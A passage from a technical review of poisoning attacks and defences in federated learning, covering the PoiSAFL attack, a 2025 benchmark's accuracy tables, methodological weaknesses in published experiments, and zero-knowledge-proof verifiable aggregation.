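The attacker can also gain influence by having its clients send updates more often. If 5% of clients are malicious and each reports five times as often as an honest client, they supply about 21% of the updates. A server could counter this by limiting how often each client may contribute, though this would slow training somewhat.

PoiSAFL exploits both weaknesses. The attacker prepares its malicious models in three steps:

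1. It trains a starting model to avoid correct answers.
2. It trains each malicious model to imitate the starting model while also learning from the true labels. This keeps the loss low enough to pass tests on trusted data, and keeps the predictions confident enough to pass defences that reject uncertain models.
3. It adjusts the malicious model's distance from honest models so that it also passes comparisons between clients.

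Pang and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy under all three kinds of defence and did more damage than earlier attacks. Operators who switch to semi-asynchronous training should therefore retest their defences, because results from synchronous training may overstate how well the defences work.

### What the 2025 benchmark found

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 attacks and 17 defences in a common framework, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID data, and one or several local steps per round, in 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks were model poisoning attacks. The table gives the test accuracy under each of these eight, in percent, averaged over the defences and training settings.

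| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Reversed updates | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Xie and colleagues' scaled reversal | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Fang and colleagues' Krum attack | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Min-Max | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| Mimic | 93.7 | 65.5 |

In the benchmark, random noise and simple reversal did as much damage as carefully optimised attacks. Fang and colleagues found that random updates hardly harmed robust rules, but they drew the random values from a normal distribution fitted to honest models, whereas in the benchmark the attacker chose the variance of the noise. Averaging over defences also favours crude attacks, since an attack that destroys the model under a few weak defences can score better than one that does moderate damage under all of them.

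In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the *A Little Is Enough* attack barely affected models trained on CIFAR-10, although the original paper reported large losses on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the small shift that the attack's formula produces. The original experiments set the shift by hand, at one standard deviation for CIFAR-10, so the benchmark is stronger evidence against the formula than against the idea of hiding malicious updates within the spread of honest ones.

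The next table gives average accuracy by defence under the eight attacks. DnC (divide-and-conquer) is a defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The server takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which clients' updates vary most, and removes the clients whose updates lie furthest along it.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 |
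| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 |
| SignGuard | 74.2 | 65.6 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 |

FLTrust came first on both datasets, but its server had trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data. DnC needed no trusted data but took 735 times as long as plain averaging in a timing test on MNIST, compared with 15 to 53 times for most of the older statistical rules. In a separate test on MNIST, raising the malicious share from 10% to 48% reduced accuracy by about 35% under Krum and only about 1% under FLTrust and DnC.

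In the benchmark, bucketing did worse than no defence, although Karimireddy and colleagues had found that it helped every robust rule they tested under the mimic attack, if only slightly for centred clipping. The benchmark combined bucketing with Krum, which was also the weakest combination in the original tests. Bucketing in pairs also halves the number of malicious clients that Krum can tolerate, to fewer than a quarter of all clients. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against using bucketing with Krum, but little evidence about bucketing with centred clipping.

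### Common faults in the experiments

The benchmark shares some weaknesses with the papers it compares. It uses two small image datasets, while deployed systems predict the next word, recognise speech or assess credit risk. Researchers have little choice because real federated datasets are usually proprietary. However, an attack that ruins a digit classifier may affect a language model differently.

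The way researchers divide the data can also be unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues used a common method, giving each client a random mix of classes, but real clients also differ in their equipment and in how carefully they label their data. According to the benchmark paper, researchers studying defences have rarely considered differences in inputs and data quality.

Papers also measure damage differently. Fang and colleagues generally report results for the final model, Mouri and colleagues average over the last tenth of training, and Shejwalkar and colleagues use the best model from any round. If accuracy reaches 80% and then collapses to 10%, the best-model method records no more harm than if training had stopped at 80%. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) concludes that inconsistent datasets, data splits, attack settings and measures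 make it hard to compare methods or judge their relevance to real systems.

A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against one designed for it. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed this for a newer group of defences based on clipping and filtering, which had done well against earlier advanced attacks. The benchmark doesn't address this problem, because it uses the Krum version of Fang and colleagues' attack against every defence. Its rankings are based on a fixed set of attacks and could change if the attacker knew the defence.

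### What cryptographic proofs can establish

All the defences above assume that the server applies its rule honestly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a design, meant for federations of institutions, that lets clients and outside auditors check that it does.

Each client sends its update to the server and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. The commitment hides the update but prevents anyone from substituting a different one later. The server adds up the updates to form a reference, measures the cosine between each update and the reference, and excludes updates below a threshold. It then takes a weighted average of the rest and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the calculation is correct without seeing the individual updates.

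The proof shows that the server calculated the cosines correctly, applied the threshold to every committed update, and averaged the ones that passed. A dishonest server can't drop a hospital's update or alter the result without auditors noticing. In an optional extension, clients also prove that their updates and stated lengths match their commitments.

None of these proofs shows that a client trained honestly. A malicious client can commit to a poisoned update, and if that update passes the threshold, the proof will correctly show that the server included it. Other systems, such as RiseFL, let the server verify that each update meets predefined constraints, but a poisoned update can meet them too. Even a proof that a client ran the training program correctly wouldn't show that its data were genuine.

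The design therefore still depends on its filter to resist poisoning, and it assumes that at most half the clients are malicious. Lesaignoux and colleagues report that accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under the attacks they tested, and that creating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they studied. The public record also does not show which updates the server rejected, or how many, so an attacker has less feedback for adjusting its updates to the threshold. This would do little to hinder PoisonedFL, which measures its success from the global models alone.

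Clients also have to trust the server, which has access to their full updates. Secure aggregation can hide individual updates by revealing only their sum, but then the server can't directly compare them, as Krum or a cosine filter requires. Comparing encrypted updates is possible but takes a lot of computation.
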